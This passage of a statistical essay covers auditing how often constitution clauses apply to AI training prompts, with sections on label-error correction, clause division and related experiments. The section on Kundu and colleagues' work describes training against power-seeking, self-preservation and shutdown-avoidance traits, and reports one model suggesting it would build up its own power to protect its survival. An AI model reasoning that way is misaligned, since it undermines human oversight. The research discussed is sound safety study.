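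In the constructed audit, the corrected estimate is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88 = 0.005, which matches the true rate of 0.5%.

The weakness is in the numerator, which is a small difference between two larger numbers. The reported rate is 2.44% and the false-alarm rate is 2%, so a slight error in the specificity can wipe out the estimate or double it:

| Specificity used in the correction | Estimated true rate |
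|---|---|
| 0.970 | −0.64% |
| 0.975 | −0.07% |
| 0.980 | 0.50% |
| 0.985 | 1.06% |
| 0.990 | 1.62% |

If an auditor checked the model on 200 irrelevant prompts, four false alarms would give a specificity of 0.98 and five would give 0.975. Errors in sensitivity change the estimate much less. Using a sensitivity of 0.80 instead of 0.90 would only raise the estimate to 0.56%.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the corrected estimate. One more false positive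 among those 32 would have made the estimate negative.

So how many irrelevant prompts would people have to check? A specificity of 0.98 measured on n such prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / n). The estimate reaches zero when the specificity drops by 0.0044, so keeping it positive requires:

n > 0.0196 × (1.96 / 0.0044)² ≈ 3,900

Even this assumes that the number of flags equals its average, but the number of false alarms among 2,000 prompts also varies by chance. Even if the model's error rates were known exactly, the margin would still be about 0.77 points either way. The model would have to label at least about 4,700 prompts to keep zero outside the interval. If it labelled 20,000, people would need to check roughly 5,000 irrelevant prompts. They would need to check nearly 100,000 to reduce the margin due to uncertainty about the specificity to 0.1 points.

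By that stage, the auditor has little reason to use the correction. To collect 3,900 irrelevant prompts at random, people would have to read about 3,920 prompts, and around 20 of those would be relevant. Counting them would give an estimate of 0.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.22 percentage points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the condition under which an estimate from corrected model labels has lower variance (the square of the standard error) than one from human labels alone. In the constructed audit, the corrected estimate has about five times the variance of the human-only estimate for the same number of human labels, even with unlimited model labels. The correction would lower the variance only if specificity exceeded about 0.996, which means fewer than about four false alarms per 1,000 irrelevant prompts. Rare clauses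 are a hard case, but the problem isn't limited to them. When Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, none met the condition, though one judge did on AlpacaEval.

The error rates should be measured on the same clause and the same kind of prompts as the audit. Reusing rates from other clauses or prompt sets saves work but is risky, because a model's accuracy as a labeler can change with the material. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well a model marked answers to biology questions, using sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction. The value was 0.53 for answers from one model and 0.18 for answers from another. For a rare clause, a shift of half a percentage point in specificity is enough to ruin the estimate.

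### What zero hits mean

If people read all 2,000 prompts and find none about accessibility, the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is t, the chance of finding nothing in n random prompts is (1 − t)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives t ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound is 3/2,000 = 0.15%.

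A clause at that bound would still be relevant to about 274 of 182,831 training prompts. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 would contain no relevant prompts about 14% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would require reading 30,000 prompts.

The rule holds only if the labeler finds every relevant prompt. If the labeler's sensitivity is 0.90, the bound rises to 0.15% / 0.90, or about 0.17%. At a sensitivity of 0.20, it is 0.75%. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, zero flags provide no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a model judge that looked for defects in the work of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge reported no defects on one data set, although human checks showed that it caught only around a fifth of the kinds of defect present.

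Zero flags would also be suspicious in the constructed audit, because a model with a specificity of 0.98 should raise about 40 false alarms. If it raised none, either that specificity was wrong for these prompts or something about the labeling had changed, and the sensitivity would be in doubt too.

### Better uses of human labels

The simplest improvement is to have people check every flagged prompt. This removes the false alarms, so the auditor no longer needs to know the model's specificity. People also read a random sample of the unflagged prompts to estimate how many relevant ones the model missed.

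This works best when the model labels many more prompts than people could read. With 20,000 prompts, it would flag about 488, of which people would confirm 90. Of the 19,512 unflagged prompts, 10 would be relevant. If people read 1,000 of these at random, each relevant prompt they found would stand for about 19.5. The estimate is:

(confirmed flags + 19.5 × relevant prompts found among the 1,000) / 20,000

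About 60% of the time, reviewers would find no relevant prompts among the 1,000 unflagged prompts, and the estimate would be 90 / 20,000 = 0.45%. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged prompts, or about 59, could still be relevant, so the rate in the sample could be as high as 0.74%. Reading more unflagged prompts would lower this limit. Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged prompts mixed together, with the model's verdicts hidden, since they might otherwise defer to the model.

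Checking flags is a special case of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the prompts into groups, samples the groups at different rates and weights the results to correct for those rates. The groups can also be based on keywords instead of a model's verdicts. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 prompts contain terms such as "screen reader", "captions" or "wheelchair", and these 1,000 include 80 of the 100 relevant prompts. If people read 488 of them and 1,000 of the remaining 19,000, they would find about 39 relevant prompts in the first group and one in the second. The unweighted share of relevant prompts would be 40 of 1,488, or 2.7%, far above the true rate. Weighting counts each relevant prompt in the first group as about two and the one in the second as 19, which brings the estimate to about 0.5%.

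*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same principle to rare violations on an online platform. A risk score makes likely violations more likely to be sampled, but is never used as a label. An auditor should treat keywords the same way, because a prompt that mentions a wheelchair may have nothing to do with accessibility, and a request to make a web page easier for a blind reader to use may contain none of the keywords.

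Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine many model labels with few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's average over all the items and subtract its average error on a random subset that people have labelled:

estimate = model's rate on all prompts − (model's rate − human rate on the checked prompts)

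In the constructed audit, this averages 2.44% − (2.44% − 0.50%) = 0.50%. The auditor doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity separately, and the method gives valid intervals for large samples however poor the model is. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently confirmed that the method's intervals were reliable in simulations of a different kind of estimate.

A valid interval can still be wide, because for a rare clause the model's errors vary more than the quantity the auditor wants to measure. The model is wrong on about 2% of the prompts, but only 0.5% are relevant. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) states that the basic method gives a narrower interval than human labels alone only if the variance of the model's labels is less than twice their covariance with the human labels. Here, the variance is 0.0238 and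 twice the covariance is 0.0088, so the basic method gives a wider interval.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies the model's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. If the model is uninformative, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In this audit, the best weight is about 0.17, so the model contributes little. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is more precise than the basic method, which is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. However, their simulations did not include rates below 10%.

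The table applies these methods to a sample of 20,000 prompts with a true rate of 0.5%, the same model labeler and 1,488 human labels. The figures come from standard variance formulas.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen with randomly chosen checks | 0.44 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.38 |
| Human labels alone | 0.18 |
| PPI++ | 0.17 |
| Sampling by keyword group, without model labels | 0.12 |
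| All 488 flags and 1,000 unflagged prompts | 0.08 |

For a clause this rare, which prompts people read matters more than which formula is used. The formulas in the first four rows use a random sample of human labels, which would contain only about seven relevant prompts. If people read the flagged prompts instead, they would see about 90 relevant ones.

These methods can be combined, but each limits how the auditor may choose which prompts to check. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works if people check extra relevant prompts, provided the model's error rates are the same for them. Lee and colleagues show that checking extra relevant prompts biases basic prediction-powered inference, so the auditor would have to reweight the checks. Song and colleagues warn against using the same labels to train a model and to correct it. For the same reason, an auditor who improves the voting prompt by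 studying its mistakes on 200 prompts needs fresh prompts to measure its remaining errors.

### Intervals for the whole histogram

A coverage histogram made from raw model labels would have almost no short bars. With a specificity of 0.98, a clause that is relevant to no prompts would get a bar of 2%, and one with a true rate of 1% would get 2.88%. If the specificity for the first clause were 0.97, its bar would be 3%, and the two clauses would be in the wrong order. The histogram should therefore show checked or corrected rates, with an interval on each bar.

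The familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works poorly for small counts. For one relevant prompt in 2,000, it gives a lower limit below zero. The Clopper-Pearson method avoids this by using the exact probabilities of each count. For 2,000 prompts that people have read, it gives these intervals:

| Relevant prompts | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 8.7% to 11.4% |
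| 10 | 0.5% | 0.24% to 0.92% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.001% to 0.28% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.18% |

The last limit is slightly above the 0.15% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Corrected rates need wider intervals because the model's error rates are also uncertain. Rogan and Gladen's interval includes this uncertainty but performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate thousands of times from random redraws of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct a classifier's count of similar pairs of reviews, redrawing both the data and the classifier's error rates. But if a check finds no false alarms, this kind of bootstrap would set the specificity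 to 100% in every redraw. Lee and colleagues' interval avoids this by adding one success and one failure to each set of checks.

The same study resampled whole papers rather than individual pairs, because pairs from the same paper are related. Red-team prompts by the same writer are also related, and about 50 people wrote most of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues studied. An auditor should therefore resample all of a writer's prompts together. Otherwise, a writer who reuses a template could make a rate look more certain than it is.

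If 75 clauses each get a 95% interval, almost four of the intervals would miss the true rate on average. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 75 intervals were right would be only about 2%. The Bonferroni method limits the chance of any miss to 5% by dividing that 5% among the clauses, and it works even if their errors are related. Each interval then needs 99.93% confidence, which makes it roughly 74% wider. The upper bound for zero hits in 2,000 prompts rises from 0.15% to 0.37%. An auditor who wants to claim that every clause exceeds some minimum rate, or who picks the rarest clause after seeing the results, should use these wider intervals. The ordinary interval is enough for a clause chosen in advance.

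Labeling 20,000 prompts against 75 clauses takes 1.5 million requests if each request covers one clause, but 20,000 if each covers the whole list. The two methods may have different error rates, because a model might overlook a rare clause in a long list, while a question about a single clause may make it more likely to find a connection. The auditor should measure the errors of the method that produces the counts, and not assume that the other method's error rates apply.

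A reasonable compromise is to label against the whole list first and then ask separately about each flagged clause. If both passes had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and their errors were independent, the second pass would raise the share of correct flags from 18% to about 91% but reduce overall sensitivity to 0.81. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a model that mislabels a prompt once may well mislabel it again. People should still check every remaining flag for rare clauses, as well as a sample of the unflagged prompts. For common clauses, checking a random sample of the flags is usually enough. A single random sample of prompts can be used for all 75 clauses.

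### What an audit report should state

To repeat an audit, another team needs the original counts as well as the percentages. A specificity of 0.98 could come from 49 correct labels out of 50 or from 4,900 out of 5,000, and only the second is precise enough to be useful for a rare clause. The table shows what a report should include, with the constructed audit of 20,000 prompts as an example.

| Item | Example for the accessibility clause |
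|---|---|
| Prompt set and sampling | Version of the set, treatment of duplicates, 20,000 prompts drawn at random, random seed |
| Level of relevance | Prompt level, judged without any answers |
| Clause and interpretation | Full wording; includes requests for accessible formats, excludes insults about disability |
| Labeler | Model version, settings, full voting prompt, whole list of clauses in one request |
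| Flagged prompts | 488 flagged, 488 checked, 90 relevant |
| Unflagged prompts | 19,512 unflagged, 1,000 checked at random, none relevant |
| Human labels | Number of reviewers, what they could see, how they settled disagreements |
| Estimate | 0.45%, or up to 0.74% of the sample allowing for missed prompts |
| Further uncertainty | About 0.1 points either way from the draw of the 20,000 prompts |
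| Number of clauses | 75 tested; interval not adjusted because the auditor chose this clause in advance |
| Untested assumptions | The reviewers' labels are correct |

The team should also publish the individual labels and sampling weights, along with the prompts if it can. Others could then re-estimate how often the clause is relevant under a different interpretation, such as one that includes insults about disability, without relabeling every prompt.

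## How the division into clauses changes the count

Before auditors can measure how often a clause is relevant, they have to decide what counts as one clause. Researchers who divided the same documents have ended up with very different numbers of clauses.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution has 58 numbered principles. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in it, because some principles contain several ideas and others repeat one. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, uses 49 statements, presumably after merging or dropping some near-duplicates.

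The 2026 constitution is harder to divide into clauses than its predecessor. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, gives its length as 79 pages. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the old document used short, precise rules, while the new one favours broad values and argues for each. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, drew 205 testable tenets from the new constitution and 197 from OpenAI's Model Spec.

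Others have divided the Model Spec into fewer or more parts. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which covers 225 "focus areas". Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) extracted 405 rules in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*.

| Document | What counts as one unit | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution, 2023 | Statement (Ahmed and colleagues) | 49 |
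| | Numbered principle | 58 |
| | Distinct idea (Huang and colleagues) | 95 |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Testable tenet (Jakkli and colleagues) | 205 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Statement, 2025 version (Ahmed and colleagues) | 46 |
| | Testable tenet (Jakkli and colleagues) | 197 |
| | Focus area, text-only sections (Guo and Wolfe) | 225 |
| | Rule, August 2026 version (Xie and colleagues) | 405 |

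OpenAI revised the Model Spec between these counts, but much of the ninefold range probably comes from how finely each team divided the text.

### Where to split a sentence

Xie and colleagues needed a complete list of rules because they were looking for rules that contradict each other. OpenAI had already marked 279 passages with short codes, and most of these are rules. The researchers found many unmarked rules and had a coding agent add 126 marks.

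A statement counted as a rule only if it was addressed to the assistant and was specific enough for a reader to judge whether an answer complied. "The assistant may refuse" counted because it grants a permission, while "the assistant may encounter errors" did not because it only describes a possibility. Definitions, examples, reasons and restatements of other rules did not count.

The researchers normally kept a sentence whole if it listed several actions, but split it if it stated separable policies, for instance if it went from forbidding something to allowing something. They kept a qualification with the rule it narrowed, but treated a permission to do something otherwise restricted as a separate rule.

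These conventions would split some of the 2023 clauses. Under the medical clause in Anthropic's list of 58, the judge should prefer the response that does not offer medical advice, but a note in brackets allows general questions about biology and medicine. That note would become a separate clause. Without the split, an audit could miss a gap, because a prompt set could contain many requests for a diagnosis and no general questions about how a disease spreads. The single count for medicine would be high, even though the set had no prompts for which discussing medicine is the right thing to do.

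### One bar or three

The public constitution has a clause for choosing the response that "least endorses misinformation, and that least expands on conspiracy theories or violence". If the whole clause is relevant to 30% of comparisons, its parts might have very different rates, such as 28% for violence, 3% for misinformation and 0.1% for conspiracy theories. These figures are invented, but violence was also more common than misinformation in the red-team conversations that Ganguli and colleagues studied.

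The table shows the expected number of matched comparisons if the judge applies one randomly drawn clause to each of 182,831 comparisons. Splitting this clause into three raises the number of clauses in the constitution from 75 to 77.

| Part | Activation rate | Matched, one clause | Matched, three clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 28% | 683 | 665 |
| Misinformation | 3% | 73 | 71 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |
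| Any of these | 30% | 731 | |

The parts add up to 31.1% because some comparisons involve more than one of them. In general, the rate of a merged clause is at least that of its most common part and at most the sum of its parts, which here means between 28% and 31.1%. The merged bar would therefore look almost the same if no comparison involved a conspiracy theory. The lower limit can fail at comparison level because the parts may favour different answers. If one answer is less violent but repeats a conspiracy theory, the merged clause may not favour either.

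Splitting the clause reveals the gap but would hardly change the number of matched comparisons for each part. The judge would apply the three new clauses a total of about 7,100 times, compared with about 2,400 for the merged clause, but nearly all of the extra draws would fall on comparisons that the new clauses don't fit.

Splitting also changes any summary of the histogram. The average rate for this material drops from 30% to about 10%, and the number of clauses below 1% rises from zero to one. Someone could make the chart look better without adding any prompts by merging every rare clause into a common one. An auditor could rule this out by publishing the list of clauses before labeling begins.

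Merging near-duplicate clauses, by contrast, reduces the matched training data for the norm they share. Four of the 58 clauses prefer the response least likely to offend people from non-western or less industrialised backgrounds. If each is relevant to the same 1% of comparisons, the four together get about 126 matched comparisons. A single merged clause in a list of 55 would get about 33. The bar would be just as high, but the norm would have lost about three quarters of its matched training data. Repeating a norm in a constitution therefore gives it, in effect, more weight. Huang and colleagues note that the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's list. They merged similar public statements partly to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it.

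An auditor should therefore keep two lists of clauses. A list that splits clauses into their separate parts is better for finding gaps. Calculating matched comparisons requires a list of the clauses exactly as the judge received them in training, including duplicates.

### Clauses with conditions

Whether a clause applies often depends on a condition that its wording leaves out. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied rules for company chatbots and gave each rule three fields. The *trigger* is the situation in which the rule applies, the *scope* is the part of the response it governs, and the *effect* is what it requires, permits or forbids there. They point out that a rule such as "do not give medical advice" omits its trigger, so someone has to supply it.

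The legal clause in Anthropic's list has three parts in this format: a rule against specific legal advice, a recommendation to suggest a lawyer instead, and permission to answer general questions about the law. The table shows one possible reading of the clause.

| Trigger | Scope | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| User asks what to do in their own legal matter | Advice on that matter | Prohibit |
| User asks what to do in their own legal matter | Referral to a lawyer | Direct the user elsewhere |
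| User asks how the law works in general | General explanation | Permit |

The top two rows have the same trigger, so they have the same prompt-level rate and need only one bar. Their comparison-level rates can differ. If both answers avoid giving advice but only one suggests seeing a lawyer, only the referral is relevant to the comparison. For a prompt-level count, it makes sense to split a clause wherever the trigger changes. A comparison-level count may need further splits by scope and effect.

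Labelers can disagree about how to fill in even a fixed format. Liu and colleagues had two language models check whether 120 of these records were faithful to the original rules, and the models agreed on 80.8% of them. An auditor who has a model divide the constitution should therefore have people check the list before using it to label prompts.

The researchers' procedure would also have to be less selective for an audit. They wanted rules that would make good tests, so they told the model to merge repeated rules and keep only the most informative ones. The 30 invented companies had 882 rules, but the final set has only 480 records. The researchers also allowed only six kinds of effect, and they generally left out requirements about presentation or accessibility, which didn't fit any of the six. A histogram based on this procedure might omit the public constitution's accessibility clause,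 which would be worse than showing it with a count of zero.

Some clauses depend on conditions that are rare in red-team prompts. The public constitution has a clause for choosing the response that asks for clarification "if unsure what the question is". A request for help stealing from a shop is usually clear, so this clause is probably relevant to few red-team prompts, even though unclear questions are common in ordinary use.

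Other clauses apply only when two values conflict. The constitution in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), written for experiments on how models rank values, has 26 clauses: ten principles for individual values, twelve priority rules and four conditional or overriding rules. A rule that privacy outranks helpfulness, for example, matters only if the most helpful answer would reveal something private. If 5% of prompts involve privacy, this rule is relevant to at most 5% of prompts, and to far fewer if most of those involve no conflict.

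### Clauses that nearly always apply

At the other extreme, the public constitution has clauses that favor the response that is "as truthful as possible" and the one that is most easily understandable. These clauses are relevant to almost any prompt. Their prompt-level rates would be close to 100% on nearly any prompt set, so an auditor would learn very little from their bars.

Clauses that apply to every prompt also distort averages. In the invented ten-prompt histogram at the start, the average rate of the five clauses was 32%. Without the general clause on harm, which applied to every prompt, the average falls to 15%. Listing such clauses separately would be clearer.

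Counting relevance at the comparison level helps with honesty, because two truthful answers to an easy question may not differ in honesty. It helps less with clarity, because one answer is nearly always a little clearer than the other.

It is more informative to count the situations in which such a clause is hard to follow. For example, Xie and colleagues quote a Model Spec rule that requires the assistant to point out possible false premises in a request. This is a conditional form of honesty, so an auditor can count the prompts that contain a false premise. Other counts could cover questions the model can't answer reliably and requests for feedback where the truth is unwelcome. The auditor chooses these situations, so the report should separate them from the constitution's own clauses.

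### A test prompt for every clause

Tests of whether models follow their constitutions usually include prompts for every clause. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 think up situations for each statement and write prompts for them. The same model answered the prompts and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then chose 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly over the scores, to elicit both compliant and non-compliant answers. If we count each prompt only for the statement it was written to test, each of Anthropic's 49 statements has 20 of the 980 prompts, or about 2%.

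That histogram reflects the researchers' design. Jakkli and colleagues likewise wrote scenarios for each of the 205 tenets, which makes their test broad but does not show that any of the tenets were relevant to Anthropic's training prompts. Good performance on the test does not show this either, because a model may have learned the behaviour from other training data or from a similar clause.

In the *SpecEval* tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's statements 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's 79% of the time. OpenAI's later test has 596 prompts, between two and three per focus area, and compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores are not weighted by importance or by how often each situation occurs in real use. These averages also depend on how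 the clauses are divided. If each clause gets the same number of prompts, splitting one into three triples its weight in the score.

A bundled clause can also make a result hard to interpret. Under one statement in the Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but also give a disclaimer and only generic advice. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, and Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the statement's wording. Separate scores for each part would have shown that the models complied with the instruction to try to prevent harm but not with the limits on advice.

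Test prompts written for a rare clause can be useful in an audit, because a random sample may contain too few relevant prompts to measure how many of them a labeler catches. At least one OpenAI researcher reviewed each of the 596 test prompts to check that it meaningfully tests its focus area. But these prompts are probably more obviously relevant to the clause than ordinary prompts are, so an audit that uses them would tend to overestimate the labeler's sensitivity.

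### Requirement coverage in software testing

Software engineers have a similar problem when they judge whether a set of tests is thorough enough. They often measure the share of lines of code that the tests run, but this cannot reveal a missing feature, because a missing feature has no lines to run. For programs that a language model writes from a description, *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how many of the written requirements the tests cover.

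One of their examples is a function that takes two whole numbers, n and m. It has three requirements:

1. Compute the average of the whole numbers from n to m.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number and convert it to binary.
3. Return −1 if n is greater than m.

If the program omits the third requirement, two tests with n smaller than m can run every line of the program and pass. Requirement coverage would show that the third requirement is untested.

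To decide whether a test covers a requirement, the method first asks a language model whether the test follows from the full description, and records how much probability it gives to "yes". It then makes the model pay more attention to one requirement and asks again. If "yes" becomes sufficiently more likely, the test covers that requirement. The score is:

requirement coverage = requirements covered by at least one test / all requirements

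Tambon and colleagues tried this on 164 Python problems from HumanEval+ and 112 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, using two open models to measure coverage. Test sets with higher coverage had a better chance of finding faults, even among sets of the same size. With three tests for each HumanEval+ problem, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the estimated chance by 39 percentage points with one model and 15 with the other. On LiveCodeBench the gains were 7 and 9 points. They shrank as the number of tests grew.

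The researchers then had GPT-4.1-nano write more tests for programs whose faults the existing tests had missed. They gave it either the description with the uncovered requirements marked or the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked.

| Faults found | Guided by requirements | Guided by code |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 programs) | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (68 programs) | 57.4% | 23.5% |

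Better coverage may not explain the whole difference. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code made 54 of the 88 programs behave wrongly but detected only 16 of the faults. For the rest of those 54 programs, the tests presumably expected the wrong result, perhaps because reading the faulty code misled the model that wrote them. Looking for uncovered requirements still seems useful for finding gaps, although it left about half of the faults undetected.

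An empty bar in a coverage histogram is useful for the same reason. If the labeler is reliable and the sample is large enough, an empty bar identifies a norm that is relevant to hardly any of the prompts. Software coverage is less helpful for deciding how much coverage is enough, because a single test can cover a requirement, whereas a preference model probably needs more than one comparison to learn a norm.

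A full bar is weaker evidence, as the same example shows. According to the method, two tests cover the requirement about rounding and binary. One uses the numbers 1 to 5, which average 3, and the other uses 7 to 13, which average 10. Both averages are whole numbers, so a program that dropped the fraction instead of rounding would pass. A test with the numbers 1 and 2, which average 1.5, would catch the error. Treating rounding and conversion as separate requirements might have exposed the gap, but only if the labeler asked whether a test needs rounding, not just whether it involves the function that rounds.

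A clause against violence could have the same weakness. The prompts in its bar might be almost all crude threats, with none about war history or crime fiction, where it is harder to decide what the clause requires. Xie and colleagues found a related difficulty in the Model Spec. If a user asks for a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal, one rule calls for stating clearly that slavery is wrong, and another calls for writing the piece without imposing a point of view. Each rule could be relevant to hundreds of prompts in a set that includes none where the two conflict.

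Such combinations are common in at least one real setting. Liu and colleagues had people label 1,000 exchanges from a company's chatbots by how many of its policies applied:

| Policies that applied | Exchanges | Responses with errors |
|---|---|---|
| None clearly | 183 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 9.4% |
| More than one | 476 | 29.0% |

The researchers also wrote prompts that required a chatbot to handle several policies at once, along with simpler versions that each involved only one policy. Five models made errors on 31% of the combined prompts but on 3% of the simpler ones. The number of policies was apparently not the main cause, because prompts with several policies that did not interact had an error rate of 1.3%.

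A histogram with one bar per clause cannot show whether the prompts include these interactions. An auditor can add bars for pairs of clauses, but 75 clauses form 2,775 pairs, most of which would rarely apply to the same request. It would be more practical to add bars only for pairs whose triggers can plausibly occur together and whose effects differ, such as a permission to explain the law and a ban on specific legal advice.

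## How much relevant data changes behaviour

No one appears to have published the minimum activation rate or number of matched comparisons that a clause needs before it changes a model's behaviour. Clifford and colleagues define how to measure a clause's coverage and accuracy, but set no level at which a clause becomes worth training on. The closest published figures are for broad classes of harmful prompts. For single clauses, we have to rely on experiments that changed the prompts, the clauses or the number of relevant examples and tested the result.

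### Separating the clauses from the prompts

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a general instruction to do what is best for humanity could replace clauses about particular faults. They chose five faults a model might show: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for copying itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. A model wrote 98,777 questions about these faults, almost 20,000 for each. Another model wrote two answers to every question, and a judge compared them under one of four clauses written for that fault.

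The judge drew only from the four clauses for the trait in question, so it applied each of the 20 clauses to about 4,900 comparisons with relevant prompts. If it had drawn from all 20 regardless of the prompt, the formula for matched comparisons gives only about 990 per clause.

Kundu and colleagues trained three preference models that allow a controlled comparison:

| Preference model | Questions | Clauses |
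|---|---|---|
| Trait | 98,777 on the five traits | 20 specific clauses |
| Special | The same questions and answers | Nine general clauses on the good of humanity |
| General | 97,706 on a wider range of traits | The same nine general clauses |

The trait and special models differ only in their clauses, so any gap between them comes from the wording the judge used. The special and general models share their clauses, so any gap between them comes from the questions and their answers. The trait and general models differ in both ways, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

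The tests covered nine behaviours: desires for power, survival, self-replication and a self-identity, a desire not to be shut down, desires to keep options open and to gain more options, discomfort with a lack of power, and risk-seeking. Each behaviour had about 1,000 questions, and each question had a harmless answer and at least one risky one. The score is how often the preference model rated the harmless answer higher. Guessing would score 50%, or 45% on the survival questions because some of them have more than one risky answer.

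At 175 billion parameters, the trait model scored slightly higher on average than the other two, though on some behaviours all three scored almost the same. Kundu and colleagues show most of the scores only in charts. The only score they give in the text is for self-identity, where the models with general clauses did worst and picked the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time.

That weak result is informative because the special model had trained on 19,804 questions about self-identity, which almost any developer would call good coverage. The researchers suggest that the link between an AI system's self-identity and the good of humanity is tenuous. If so, the general clauses often gave the judge little reason to prefer either answer. The prompts were about self-identity, but the clauses were probably not relevant to many of the comparisons.

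The near-equality on other behaviours is harder to interpret. It may mean that a model can learn about power or survival from a general clause and fewer questions on those subjects. But the general set included questions about the five original traits, and the model that wrote the set was given example questions only about those five. Many of the set's questions, such as what the model would do to assert independence from human overlords, could have come from the targeted set. Kundu and colleagues did not count how many questions in the general set concerned each trait, so we can't tell how much less relevant data the general model was trained on than the special one.

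The general model did better than the special one on a separate test of ordinary harmfulness, such as toxic or unethical answers. The broader questions seem to have helped, even though neither set was written to address this kind of harm.

Kundu and colleagues trained the trait model three times with the same questions, clauses and judge, but with answers written by models of 6.4, 22 and 175 billion parameters. The smallest model's answers consistently gave the best results. The researchers tentatively suggest that a small model's two answers differ more in meaning, while a large model's may differ only in phrasing. If so, the clauses would be relevant to more of the small model's comparisons, even though the prompts were the same. The researchers did not measure how often the answers differed in this way, however, and making the large model's output more random had little effect.

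The preference model's size also mattered. On the same training data, performance jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the general clauses seemed to work only at the larger size. An amount of relevant data that is enough for one model may therefore have little effect on another.

Kundu and colleagues then used preference models as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a quarter of the prompts were about the problematic traits. One model was trained on the same trait prompts as the others, but its preference model had learned from red-team comparisons under the 2022 clauses. It did not adequately learn to avoid the traits. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it suggested, among other things, building up its own power. The models trained for the good of humanity expressed far less of this. Relevant prompts during reinforcement learning evidently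 do not make up for what the comparisons lack, although this test can't show whether the cause was missing prompts or missing clauses.

### Results for individual clauses in C3AI

*C3AI* comes closer to testing what a particular clause achieves. Its researchers trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data. One version used clauses drawn at random from Anthropic's list of 58. The other used a subset of 15, chosen by analysing which clauses tend to favour the same answers. Both used odds ratio preference optimisation, which, like the direct preference optimisation in Naik's project, needs no separate preference model.

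If the clauses were drawn evenly, each clause in the longer list was used to judge about 194 conversations, and each clause in the shorter list about 749. A clause relevant to 1% of the comparisons would have been matched with about two relevant ones in the longer list and seven or eight in the shorter list.

To test each clause, the researchers collected answers from the trained model and the original model to 300 new harmlessness prompts. A judge then used the clause to choose between the two answers to each prompt. A score above 50% means the judge preferred the trained model. The table shows some of the highest and lowest scores.

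| Clause | Among the 15? | 58-clause model | 15-clause model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression | Yes | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Caution on medical advice | No | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Minimal assumptions | No | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| Friendly response | No | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Humanity first | Yes | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Ethical sensitivity | Yes | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Average of all 58 | | 45.5% | 45.9% |

The models did best mainly on negatively framed clauses, which describe something to avoid, and worst mainly on positively framed ones. There are exceptions in both directions. For instance, ethical sensitivity is negatively framed but has the lowest score.

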